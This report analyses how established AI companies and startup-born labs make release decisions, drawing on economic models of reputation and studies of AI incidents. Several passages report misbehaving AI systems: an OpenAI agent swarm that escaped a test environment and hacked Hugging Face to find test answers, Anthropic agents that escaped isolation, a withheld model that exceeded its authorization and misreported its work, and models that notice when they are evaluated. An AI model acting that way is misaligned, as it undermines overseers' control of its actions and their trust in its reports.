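# How established AI companies and startups decide to release models, and the role of reputational risk

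## What a release decision is, and which labs count as established or as startups

A release decision is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's choice about whether, when, to whom and with which safeguards to make a model available. A model is the trained system that a product runs on. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, is a product that runs on the company's GPT models. Companies make most of these choices themselves, under pressure from governments, customers, investors and rivals, and two companies with similar models can choose differently.

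In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made different release decisions about new models. Anthropic, the San Francisco lab behind the Claude models, published a 245-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release the model generally because it was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws in software. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (Buntz, 2026, *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*).

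The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos on the same cyber attacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the hardest isolated tasks and Mythos on 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. The institute also had the models attempt a 32-step break-in on a simulated company network without active defenses, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. No other model had finished it. Because Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, GPT-5.5 was the first model the institute had tested that could complete the break-in and was available to ordinary subscribers.

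The two models were less alike in other respects. Buntz compared nine published results on general benchmarks and found Mythos clearly ahead on six, including a software-engineering test where it led by 77.8% to 58.6%, though he warns that the comparison is imprecise. Anthropic may well have been holding the stronger model overall, but the two were level on the danger it gave as its reason for waiting.

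OpenAI could point to its safeguards to explain why it released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic withheld its own model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI told customers the model came with its strongest safeguards to date, including tighter limits on sensitive cybersecurity requests and monitoring for repeated misuse, and that nearly 200 early-access partners had tried it first. OpenAI may also have judged the danger smaller than Anthropic did, or have been unwilling to leave the market to a rival whose withheld model was already alarming central bankers. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons mattered most. The companies' ages don't explain the difference, because both began as startups and neither had yet sold shares on a stock exchange.

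### The choices inside a release

A company can decide separately whether, when and to whom to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI released one model and held back another, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-5.5 before outside programmers did. A company does not always control who gets access. In the summer of 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round*, 2026).

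Documentation is a choice as well. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, separates the model itself from the material that outsiders need to analyze its risks, such as test results and details of the training data, and from the code and settings they would need to build a copy. A company can hand over any of these and keep the rest. Solaiman also sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For the labs compared here, four forms cover most of the ground, from the least open to the most:

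- **Internal use:** only the company's own staff and systems run the model.
- **Selected testers:** the company admits chosen outside firms or researchers, on conditions.
- **Hosted chat or programming interface:** customers send the model requests, and it stays on servers the company controls.
- **Downloadable weights:** anyone can copy the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own machines.

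A staged release moves a model along this list, or to larger groups within one form, with checks before each step.

A company gives up control of a model as it opens up access. While it hosts the model, it can watch for risky behavior, limit how much a customer uses and revoke access. Once the weights are public, it can't reliably do any of this, and users can remove the safety controls. Publishing weights is also hard to undo. Stability AI, a British startup, planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman notes that openness also has benefits, since outside researchers can examine a downloadable model far more closely and power over the technology is less concentrated in a few rich companies.

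Keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for risk assessments that also cover the models labs use only internally.

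People arguing about releases often cite system cards and safety frameworks. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers usually publish it with the model, though Anthropic published one for Mythos without a general release. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards before release. The company writes it in advance so that outsiders can later check a particular decision against it.

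Two labs can both publish a system card and disclose very different amounts. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi reviewed OpenAI's card section by section, including its coverage of disallowed content, accidental deletion of users' data, and attempts to trick the model past its rules. He found it "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent cards and doubted that its tests would have caught a new problem, although he thought the model was unlikely to pose big new risks. This is one reader's judgment, and length is a poor measure of candor.

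### Two kinds of lab

Some early evidence suggests that older and younger AI companies release models differently. Solaiman surveyed prominent generative systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that Google and DeepMind, both then part of Alphabet, most often kept theirs closed, while OpenAI most often offered restricted access. Model size complicates the comparison, because small language models tended to be open regardless of who made them, and the large companies built many of the biggest models. The survey also ends before the commercial race that followed ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the difference holds in 2026.

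In this report, an established company is a lab that belongs to a company with large older businesses, such as Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet. A startup-born lab began as a young company on outside investment, whatever its size or ownership today. As of December 2026, the main labs are classified as follows.

| Lab | Kind | Origin | Owner | Publicly traded shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
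| Google DeepMind | Established | Google's merger of two in-house labs, 2023 | Alphabet | Yes, Alphabet's |
| Meta | Established | In-house research lab, 2013 | Meta Platforms | Yes |
| Microsoft | Established | In-house research; Microsoft AI division since 2024 | Microsoft | Yes |
| Amazon | Established | In-house teams | Amazon | Yes |
| Alibaba | Established | In-house teams; Qwen models since 2023 | Alibaba Group | Yes, New York and Hong Kong |
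| OpenAI | Startup-born | Nonprofit, 2015; outside investors from 2019 | Nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, other investors, staff | No |
| Anthropic | Startup-born | Former OpenAI researchers, 2021 | Public and private investors; founders hold about 10% | Yes, Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 |
| xAI | Startup-born | Elon Musk, 2023 | SpaceX, since February 2026 | Only SpaceX's, Nasdaq, since 12 June 2026 |
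| Mistral | Startup-born | Former DeepMind and Meta researchers, Paris, 2023 | Founders and investors, among them ASML and Samsung | No |
| DeepSeek | Startup-born | Liang Wenfeng, Hangzhou, 2023 | Liang in control, with outside investors | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Startup-born | Tsinghua University researchers, 2019 | Public shareholders and earlier backers | Yes, Hong Kong, since 8 January 2026 |
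| Moonshot | Startup-born | Yang Zhilin, Beijing, 2023 | Founder and investors, among them Alibaba and Tencent | No |

The last column no longer separates established labs from startups. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Z.ai had listed earlier, in January, and The Straits Times' *China's OpenAI rival Zhipu rises after $715 million IPO* describes it as the first major Chinese generative AI startup to do so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks his company will be ready to list in 2027 (The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026)), and The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reports similar plans at Moonshot.

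Ownership also blurs the line between established companies and startups. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX combines with xAI at a $1.25-trillion valuation*, 2026) and then listed in June. Judged only by its current ownership, xAI would be grouped with Google DeepMind as a lab inside a company with a big older business. Established companies also own shares in their young competitors, so a startup's launch can earn money for a company it competes with. Google and Microsoft bought Anthropic shares in the private sale that accompanied its listing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has backed both Z.ai and Moonshot.

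For these reasons, we label labs by origin and note where using present ownership would change a result. The main argument for this is that most of the evidence on releases comes from before 2026. Anthropic has made nearly all its release decisions as a private company, and xAI made most of its own before SpaceX bought it. If the labels followed ownership, both labs would switch categories partway through the record, and a comparison between established companies and startups would partly reflect the relabeling.

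Some labs are hard to classify by origin. DeepMind started as a London startup in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, but it counts as established because the present lab, which makes the Gemini models, took shape inside Google. OpenAI relied on donations before it had investors. DeepSeek is the hardest to classify. Its founder, Liang, also founded a hedge fund that paid for the lab's early work, and he held nearly 90% of DeepSeek until its first fundraising round in 2026. He kept control after that round by having most backers invest through a partnership he manages, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released the models that made it well known, so findings about venture funding may not apply to it.

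### What makes a release careful

Companies rarely describe their own releases as careless, so outsiders need signs they can check. The five used here are testing, willingness to hold back, safeguards, disclosure, and few failures, quickly corrected. They have close counterparts in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, recommended practices from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Under the guidance, developers should evaluate a model before release and have people attack it, define when they should not release a model, restrict unsafe uses, publish test methods and results along with their gaps, and monitor the model after release and respond when something goes wrong.

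Each sign can mislead if taken alone. Testing is one such sign, but Anthropic concedes in the prospectus it wrote for investors before listing that models may notice when they are being evaluated, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Holding back a model is more convincing when the lab gives something up by doing so, and less convincing when the model was not ready to sell anyway. Safeguards that work on a hosted model may stop working once its weights are published.

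The failure record is the easiest to misread. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, other labs searched their own systems. Anthropic found that its agents had also got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, and Google and Meta made similar disclosures. None of these failures were on the labs' records until they looked. A lab that searches hard and publishes what it finds will show more failures than one that does neither, so the number of failures means little unless we also know how the lab searches and what it publishes.

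Speed is not one of the five. A company can be late because it is short of chips or because its model does badly against a rival's, and from outside such a delay looks the same as one that the safety staff demanded. The difference is how the company spends the time. In late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News reports that the company plans to use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. Amodei said that no particular safety problem had prompted the delay. The delay counts as careful only if Anthropic does this work.

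Quick releases are harder to judge. Anthropic released one model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and another six days after that. The dates alone do not show carelessness, because a lab can test a model for months before anyone outside hears of it. Still, Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so a lab that replaces its best model every few weeks will struggle to finish such research on one model before releasing the next. Acting quickly is the careful choice, however, when a released model starts doing harm.

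## How reputational risk works and what AI failures have cost companies

A company that holds back a model immediately loses sales and attention, while the benefit is avoiding a failure. A company that cares only about money will hold back if it expects the failure to cost more than the delay. Fines and damages make up part of that cost. The rest is reputational and comes from customers leaving, staff quitting, investors selling or officials turning hostile after they see the failure.

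How strongly reputational risk deters a company depends more on its value and prospects than on its age. Established companies are usually thought to be deterred more, because they have profitable older businesses that a bad chatbot could damage, while a startup with one product and a year's cash has little to lose. That reasoning is sound but incomplete. There is little evidence on what AI failures have cost companies.

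### Reputation as future income

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. They assumed that managers care only about money, not honesty. Buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, so a seller can make a cheap product and charge the price of a good one. But it can do this only once, because buyers share what they learn at no cost and all stop buying by the next period.

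Klein and Leffler showed that sellers may cheat even when word of it spreads perfectly among buyers. In a perfectly competitive market, the price of a good product can fall so close to the cost of making it that an honest seller earns nothing extra from repeat customers. The seller then loses nothing when they leave, and makes more money by cheating. The threat of losing customers deters cheating only when the price is high enough to make them worth keeping. Money sunk into a brand also helps, because the seller cannot recover it after customers leave.

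The comparison is easy to write down. Let H be the extra profit that an honest seller makes in each period, C the profit it could make in a single period by cheating, and r the interest rate. An unending stream of H is worth H/r today. The one-off C, which arrives at the end of the period, is worth C/(1 + r). Honesty pays as long as

C/H < (1 + r)/r

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating tempts the seller only if it brings in more than 21 periods' worth of honest profit. At 50%, the right-hand side is 3. A company that doubts it will survive the year cares less about later profits, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

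Shapiro (1983) argued in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* that good products sell above cost partly to compensate sellers for what they invested in earning trust. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), he had explained why reputation works imperfectly. Buyers reward quality only after a delay, so sellers who fix their quality once and for all choose a lower level than they would if buyers were fully informed.

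An AI model's safety is this kind of quality. Customers can try a chatbot's answers before subscribing, but they can't easily find out how it will behave under attack or in rare situations. Faults can also take time to emerge, so when a lab replaces its best model every few weeks, customers may learn about them only after the lab has started selling the next model. A fault still hurts the lab if customers blame the lab itself, but much less if they see it as a problem with an old version.

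In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers who catch a seller cheating on one product also refuse its other products if they cannot check their quality beforehand. This is the theoretical basis for expecting established companies to be more cautious, since a failure in Google's chatbot could make a business hesitate to buy Google's cloud services. But the argument requires that buyers can leave. Someone appalled by the chatbot may keep using Google's search engine out of habit or because nothing else suits them as well, which would limit the damage to the chatbot.

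They also noted that the more people buy from one company, the more likely a customer's friends and family are to have bought from it too, so word of poor quality sooner reaches people who can act on it, and cheating is less profitable. This gives the company with the most users more reason to be cautious, and OpenAI, which began as a startup, has a huge number of ChatGPT users.

A startup can lose most of its value at once if trust in it collapses, because investors value it almost entirely for income they expect it to earn later. Its founders are better protected than its investors. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm that cheats can't return to the same industry under a new name, but that its owner can take the same skills into another industry and do as well there as anyone else.

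### When waiting is worth the money

Suppose a company can release a model now or test it for longer. Releasing now brings a gain, G, from being early. Without the extra testing the chance of a serious failure is p0, and with it the chance falls to p1. A failure costs the company L. On average, releasing now is worth G − p0 × L to the company and waiting is worth −p1 × L. The company does better by releasing now if

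G > (p0 − p1) × L

L covers only the loss the company itself would bear. Harm to others counts only if the company loses customers, is sued or is fined as a result.

The following table uses invented numbers. In every row, more testing cuts the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%, so waiting reduces the expected loss by 5% of L.

| Company | Loss to the company from a failure (L) | Value of waiting | Gain from being early (G) | Better choice for the company |
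|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established, worth $1 trillion | $20 billion (2% of its value) | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | Wait |
| Startup, worth $2 billion | $0.6 billion (30% of its value) | $30 million | $200 million | Release |
| The same startup, when a failure would do $50 billion of harm to others | $2 billion (all it has) | $100 million | $200 million | Release |

The startup stands to lose a far larger share of its value than the established company does, but it still releases. More testing would save it an average of only $30 million (5% of $0.6 billion), while being first gains it $200 million. Raising the harm to $50 billion barely changes its reasoning. If it had to pay for all of that harm, waiting would be worth $2.5 billion, more than twelve times the gain from releasing early. But it can't lose more than the $2 billion it is worth, so it ignores the other $48 billion. Even testing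 that removed the risk completely would be worth only $200 million to it, the same as the gain from being first.

Economists call such a company judgment-proof. It is too small to pay for the harm it could cause, so the threat of paying deters it less. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the problem in 1986. A $50 billion court judgment deters the startup no more than a $2 billion one, because $2 billion is enough to bankrupt it. Losing customers can't cost it more than that either. No threat of legal or reputational loss will persuade a company to wait if G is larger than (p0 − p1) times the value of everything it owns.

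The example depends heavily on G, the gain from being early, which is 0.03% of the established company's value and 10% of the startup's. Those proportions are plausible if AI is a sideline for the established company and the startup has nothing else to sell. They are much less plausible if a rival's model threatens the established company's main business. If being early were worth $30 billion to the established company, it would release too, despite the risk of a $20 billion loss.

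The biggest labs that began as startups also no longer resemble the startup in the table. Anthropic's valuation when it listed puts it beside the established company. By this reasoning, its origin should matter little now, and it should have become more cautious as its value rose, unless G rose just as fast. But a lab may be unable to pay damages equal to its valuation, because investors would value it much lower in a disaster it had to pay for. Even a trillion-dollar lab can therefore be judgment-proof against a large enough harm.

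The rule also treats p0 and p1 as known, but no lab knows them. A lab that tests little may believe its model is safer than it is, and so see little value in testing more. Klein and Leffler's assumption about managers is also deliberately harsh. The rule accounts only for financial motives, but some people who run AI labs care about harm to strangers and may wait even when releasing would make more money.

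### What failures have done to accounts and share prices

Companies rarely report a dollar figure for an AI failure. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) cites reported impacts of about $304 million at Zillow, a US property site that had used automated price estimates to buy houses, and about $478 million at General Motors from Cruise, its driverless-taxi business. Chincholikar and Chawla also studied 307 AI incidents from 2019 to 2026 involving 21 US-listed companies, reading each company's securities filings for the 12 months after each incident. Only four incidents were specifically mentioned, and three more appeared through a legal consequence such as a lawsuit.

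Researchers have therefore turned to event studies, which measure how far a share price moved around a piece of news beyond what the market's movement would explain. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) describe the usual steps in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. The researcher first estimates from an earlier period how the share normally moves with its industry and the wider market. The researcher then predicts how the share should have moved on the day of the news, given what the industry and the market did. The abnormal return is the actual movement minus the predicted one. If a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% in the market, and the market falls 1% while the share falls 5%, the abnormal return is −3.8%. Most studies add up the abnormal returns over several days.

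News about one company can distort the industry index its shares are compared with. Johannesson and colleagues give the example of Intel, which announced in July 2020 that a new chip technology would be long delayed. Intel's shares fell, and its competitor AMD's rose. AMD's gain would raise an industry index that includes it, making Intel's fall look worse than it was. AI companies are especially prone to this problem because investors read each launch or failure as news about the whole field.

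An event study also needs a share price, and none of the labs that began as startups had one before 2026. Almost everything researchers know about how the stock market responds to AI failures comes from older listed companies, many of which use AI but don't develop it.

Song, Deng and Wang examined 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that small companies' shares fell further than large companies' did. This is limited evidence against the idea that small companies have little to lose. The startup in the invented example also faced a much higher percentage loss, but it released anyway because cutting the chance of a $600 million loss by five percentage points was worth only $30 million. Small listed companies are also a poor proxy for venture-funded labs, which have no public shareholders to alarm.

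*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at US banks and financial companies. The sample was only five companies, so one company in trouble for other reasons can produce most of the average. These companies also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than their peers. Both problems make the figure too unreliable to include in the rule.

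Cyber incidents give a firmer basis for comparison because researchers have studied them for two decades. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) collected news of incidents at 119 North American listed companies from 2012 to 2022 and found an average abnormal return of about −0.89% over the three days around each incident. Lost market value totaled $277 billion over the decade, with a median of $123 million per incident among the US companies.

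The researchers could not distinguish the average from zero after they corrected for two effects that make ordinary tests overstate statistical significance. Companies that suffer cyber incidents tend to resemble one another, so their share prices move together, and an incident can unsettle the whole market as well as its target. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of the same work by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, concludes that cyber incidents hurt companies less than earlier studies had claimed, with some exceptions. Data breaches, which expose customers' own information, cost companies an average of 1.3% of their market value, or $1.9 billion, and incidents in the health sector cost 5.2%.

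These figures allow a rough check on the worked example, in which the trillion-dollar company was better off waiting only if it expected a loss above $6 billion, or 0.6% of its value. With a loss of 0.89%, waiting is worth $445 million, so the company still waits. Maréchal and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average loss of about 0.37% after data breaches at US companies. At that rate, the company releases, because waiting is worth $185 million, less than the $300 million gain from releasing. The established company's caution in the table is based on a 2% loss, which is above the averages for both ordinary cyber incidents and data breaches. AI failures may cost companies more or less than data breaches, and no study with a good sample has settled which.

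The best-known fall in an AI developer's share price was much larger. On 8 February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8%, or about $100 billion, after an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard turned out to contain a factual error. The broad US market dropped about 1% that day, so Alphabet fell between six and seven percentage points more than the market. The shares slipped again the next day, but by mid-May they were above their price from before the error.

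That is a large loss for one wrong answer, and the answer probably caused only part of it. Microsoft had demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot the day before, and investors were working out how much this threatened Google's search advertising. The abnormal return doesn't distinguish embarrassment over the error from fear of the competitor. If the loss came mostly from fear, the episode gave Alphabet a reason to release models faster. The recovery is also hard to interpret because other news moved the shares over those three months, but it gives no sign that customers left Google.

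Investors may also lower a company's valuation before anything goes wrong. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied US-listed companies around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, grouping them by their pre-release environmental, social and governance ratings. Over roughly the next two weeks, the worst-rated fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The gap was widest among companies with more exposure to AI, and ratings for data privacy and security mattered most.

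Ceccarelli and Wang favor an explanation that uses the same two quantities as the release rule. In their model, a company that manages social risks badly is more likely to have an AI disaster and likely to lose more when it does. The chance of disaster rises with the square of the management shortfall, so moving from terrible to mediocre management helps more than moving from good to excellent. The share prices fit the model, because the worst-managed fifth of companies accounted for most of the effect. Options that protect against a crash also became relatively more expensive for the badly rated companies, while analysts did not change their profit forecasts differently for the two groups.

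The study left out technology companies to isolate the effect of using AI from that of developing it, so its result does not directly cover Google, Meta or Microsoft. The result also reflects how shareholders responded to a successful launch, and does not measure the cost of a failure. It does suggest that shareholders reward careful management of AI risk, at least in companies that adopt the technology.

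*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) measures four kinds of AI-risk news using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2016 and 2025, then tests whether the shares most sensitive to each kind earned different returns. Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect, and its peaks coincided mostly with AI laws and policy announcements. News about privacy and security, misuse, and social and environmental harm had no reliable effect. A failure at one company matters little to an investor who owns many, so share prices may not reflect the risk in advance, even if the failure would badly damage that company.

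### Which harms come back to the company

A failure hurts a company through its reputation only if people notice it, can trace it to the company, and have something to withdraw, such as their business. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The exchange was easy to understand, and people knew the chatbot was Google's. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. That probably did more lasting damage, both to the outlets' income and to press freedom in Turkey, but few of Google's customers would have heard about it, and the outlets could hardly punish Google by leaving its search results.

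*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses these two cases to introduce a much larger comparison, which checks whether actual AI harms appear among the risks companies report in their annual filings. US law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would think important, so the risk section of a filing is the company's own list of what could cost it money.

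The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and their labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had made filings both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had named that type of risk beforehand, only afterwards, or never.

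In half of the incidents (950), the company never disclosed that type of risk in its filings. Alphabet disclosed the type of harm that Gemini did to the student both before and after the incident, but it never disclosed the type of harm done to the Turkish outlets. Across all companies, filings covered 67% of system failures, in which an AI system malfunctions, gives wrong information or is compromised by an attack. They covered only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which damage the information people rely on, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

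The proportion also varied with who was harmed. Companies had left out the type of risk involved in 41% of incidents that harmed an individual or an organization, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily those harmed can hold the company to account. People whose privacy a company violates can complain, sue or close their accounts, whereas harm to the public at large rarely gives any one person a claim.

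Fraud does not fit neatly into either category. Scammers who run fake celebrity ads on Facebook harm their victims, but US law largely shields the platform from liability for what others post. In 42% of fraud incidents, the company had never disclosed the relevant type of risk, a higher share than for system failures, even though every fraud cost someone money.

Large companies differ a lot in what they disclose, but the gap between types of harm also appears within individual companies. Before the incidents happened, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk behind 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures were 60% and none for Microsoft, and 61% and 4% for Meta. So the gap isn't explained by a few companies that disclose a lot and happen to have one kind of incident.

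Some evidence goes against the idea that large companies are cautious. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72, even when their systems had injured workers or failed their own users. The researchers suggest that a single incident matters little to investors in companies that large. In the invented example, the established company waits because a failure costs it 2% of its value. If most failures instead cost it a fixed amount, such as a settlement and a week of bad headlines, the loss may be too small to justify any delay.

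The share of incidents whose risk type listed companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but nearly all of the improvement was in harms close to the product. Since 2024, companies have still not disclosed 96% of social system harms.

Companies rarely admit a particular failure. For 845 incidents, the company named the type of risk both before and after the incident. It left its wording unchanged in 45% of these cases and changed it without adding anything relevant in another 44%. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all the matched incidents. Investors have to learn what went wrong from journalists, so only failures that journalists find can damage a company's reputation.

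The study measures what companies tell investors, and its authors say they did not observe costs. If a harm is missing from the filings, it may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have disclosed the cost. The study also counted a vague sentence about AI errors as covering a specific incident, so half is an upper limit on how much the filings cover.

The study also omits companies without US-listed shares. One of them is OpenAI, which the incident databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The study cannot show whether labs that began as startups recognize a wider or narrower range of harms than established companies do. Anthropic's listing will make that comparison possible for one lab, but only for incidents from now on.

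Publicly naming a company and its fault can change the company's behavior. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which providers of commercial AI systems narrowed gaps in performance between groups of people after an independent audit published them. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Facebook shut down its face-recognition feature in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Regulators or courts were involved in the last two cases, so it is hard to tell how much embarrassment alone would have achieved.

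Reputation is a weaker deterrent when harm takes a long time to appear, even if the harm is serious and traceable. If a model's effects on children's learning or on a country's elections take five years to appear, the managers who released it may have left, and customers will be judging a product that shares little but its name with the original. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the seller can profit for many more periods before anyone stops buying.

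Reputational risk does the least to deter catastrophic failures. A company that would be ruined by a $2 billion failure has nothing more to lose from a $50 billion one, and customers would have no later chance to punish it. This argument rests on Shavell's reasoning, because incident databases record only what has already happened and can't show how companies treat such risks. Reputational risk would still help prevent catastrophes if the tests that catch smaller failures, which often come first, also catch catastrophic ones. But a lab could instead use its testing time on embarrassing answers, which reporters can find in an afternoon, and neglect dangerous abilities that nobody has yet misused.

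### When one lab's failure hurts the others

Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers know which company made what they bought. They noted that when buyers cannot tell the makers apart, a company that sells poor-quality products drives customers away from the whole industry and bears only part of the loss. AI products have brand names, but the public and its representatives don't always distinguish one lab's model from another's.

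In its prospectus, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic warns prospective investors that a serious safety incident at any advanced AI developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had done no harm. Prospectuses list possible risks, so the warning is not a forecast, but it describes a kind of damage that the release rule leaves out.

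Suppose, again with invented figures, that a disaster at one lab would cost the AI industry $100 billion, including $20 billion for the lab itself. Testing that cuts the chance of disaster by five percentage points is worth $5 billion to the industry but $1 billion to the lab. A lab that would gain $2 billion by releasing early would skip the testing, and its competitors would bear most of the added risk. Because each lab faces the same choice, all of them may test less than they would under a binding agreement. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made this argument about AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), concluding that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety and that getting them to develop AI responsibly may require helping them cooperate.

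There is only slight evidence that an AI failure at one company hurts others in its industry. Durongkadej and colleagues found that the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days after AI incidents at the five companies they studied, which is small compared with the loss they report for the companies themselves. A company can also benefit from a competitor's trouble, as AMD did from Intel's delay. If the other labs could have counted on gaining OpenAI's customers after the Hugging Face break-in, they would have had little reason to mind it.

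Whether a company's failure helps or hurts its rivals depends on what the failure reveals. AMD did well because investors believed that Intel's manufacturing problem was Intel's alone. Anthropic, Google and Meta turned out to have had failures like OpenAI's, so a customer who left OpenAI over the break-in had no obviously safer alternative. Officials had even less reason to treat it as one company's problem. Labs that share a weakness therefore have a selfish interest in one another's testing. A lab that believes its own models are safer has a commercial reason to publish test results, so that everyone can tell the difference.

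## How a rival's launch weakens a company's caution

A competitor's launch can push a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, even if the model is no safer than before. In the best-documented case, Google kept a capable chatbot from the public for more than two years, then released one less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### The chatbot Google kept to itself

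Google's chatbot Meena began as a side project of an engineer, Daniel De Freitas. Google introduced it publicly in a 2020 research paper. De Freitas's team wanted to release it, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done when it gave researchers a version of its language model GPT-2. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, then the chatbot's product manager, said they thought Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, which Google had published in 2018 after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project.

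Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design used in today's language models, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He and De Freitas wanted to put it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which released its own chatbots the next year. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

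Google considered releasing LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, says the company dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy. That August, Google gave the public limited access to LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which offered structured scenarios instead of open conversation.

In early December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an employee asked at a Google staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, Google's AI lead, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the technology's "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reports. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, he and Pichai feared that a chatbot's mistakes would make users trust Google's other products less. Both outlets relied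 on CNBC's account. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this fear in a company that sells many products under one name.

### Code red and the launch of Bard

Google's leaders were changing course in the same month. The *New York Times* reported, in an article carried by Deccan Herald, that Pichai had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, though Pichai later said he was not the one who declared it (Fortune, 2023). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, returned for several meetings and approved plans to add chatbot features to the search engine. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023.

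An internal Google slide presentation from this period set two standards. For a chatbot version of search, Google's priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products it accepted a lower bar and would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without promising to prevent it. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of possible harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). In the presentation, Google called this a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that this obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

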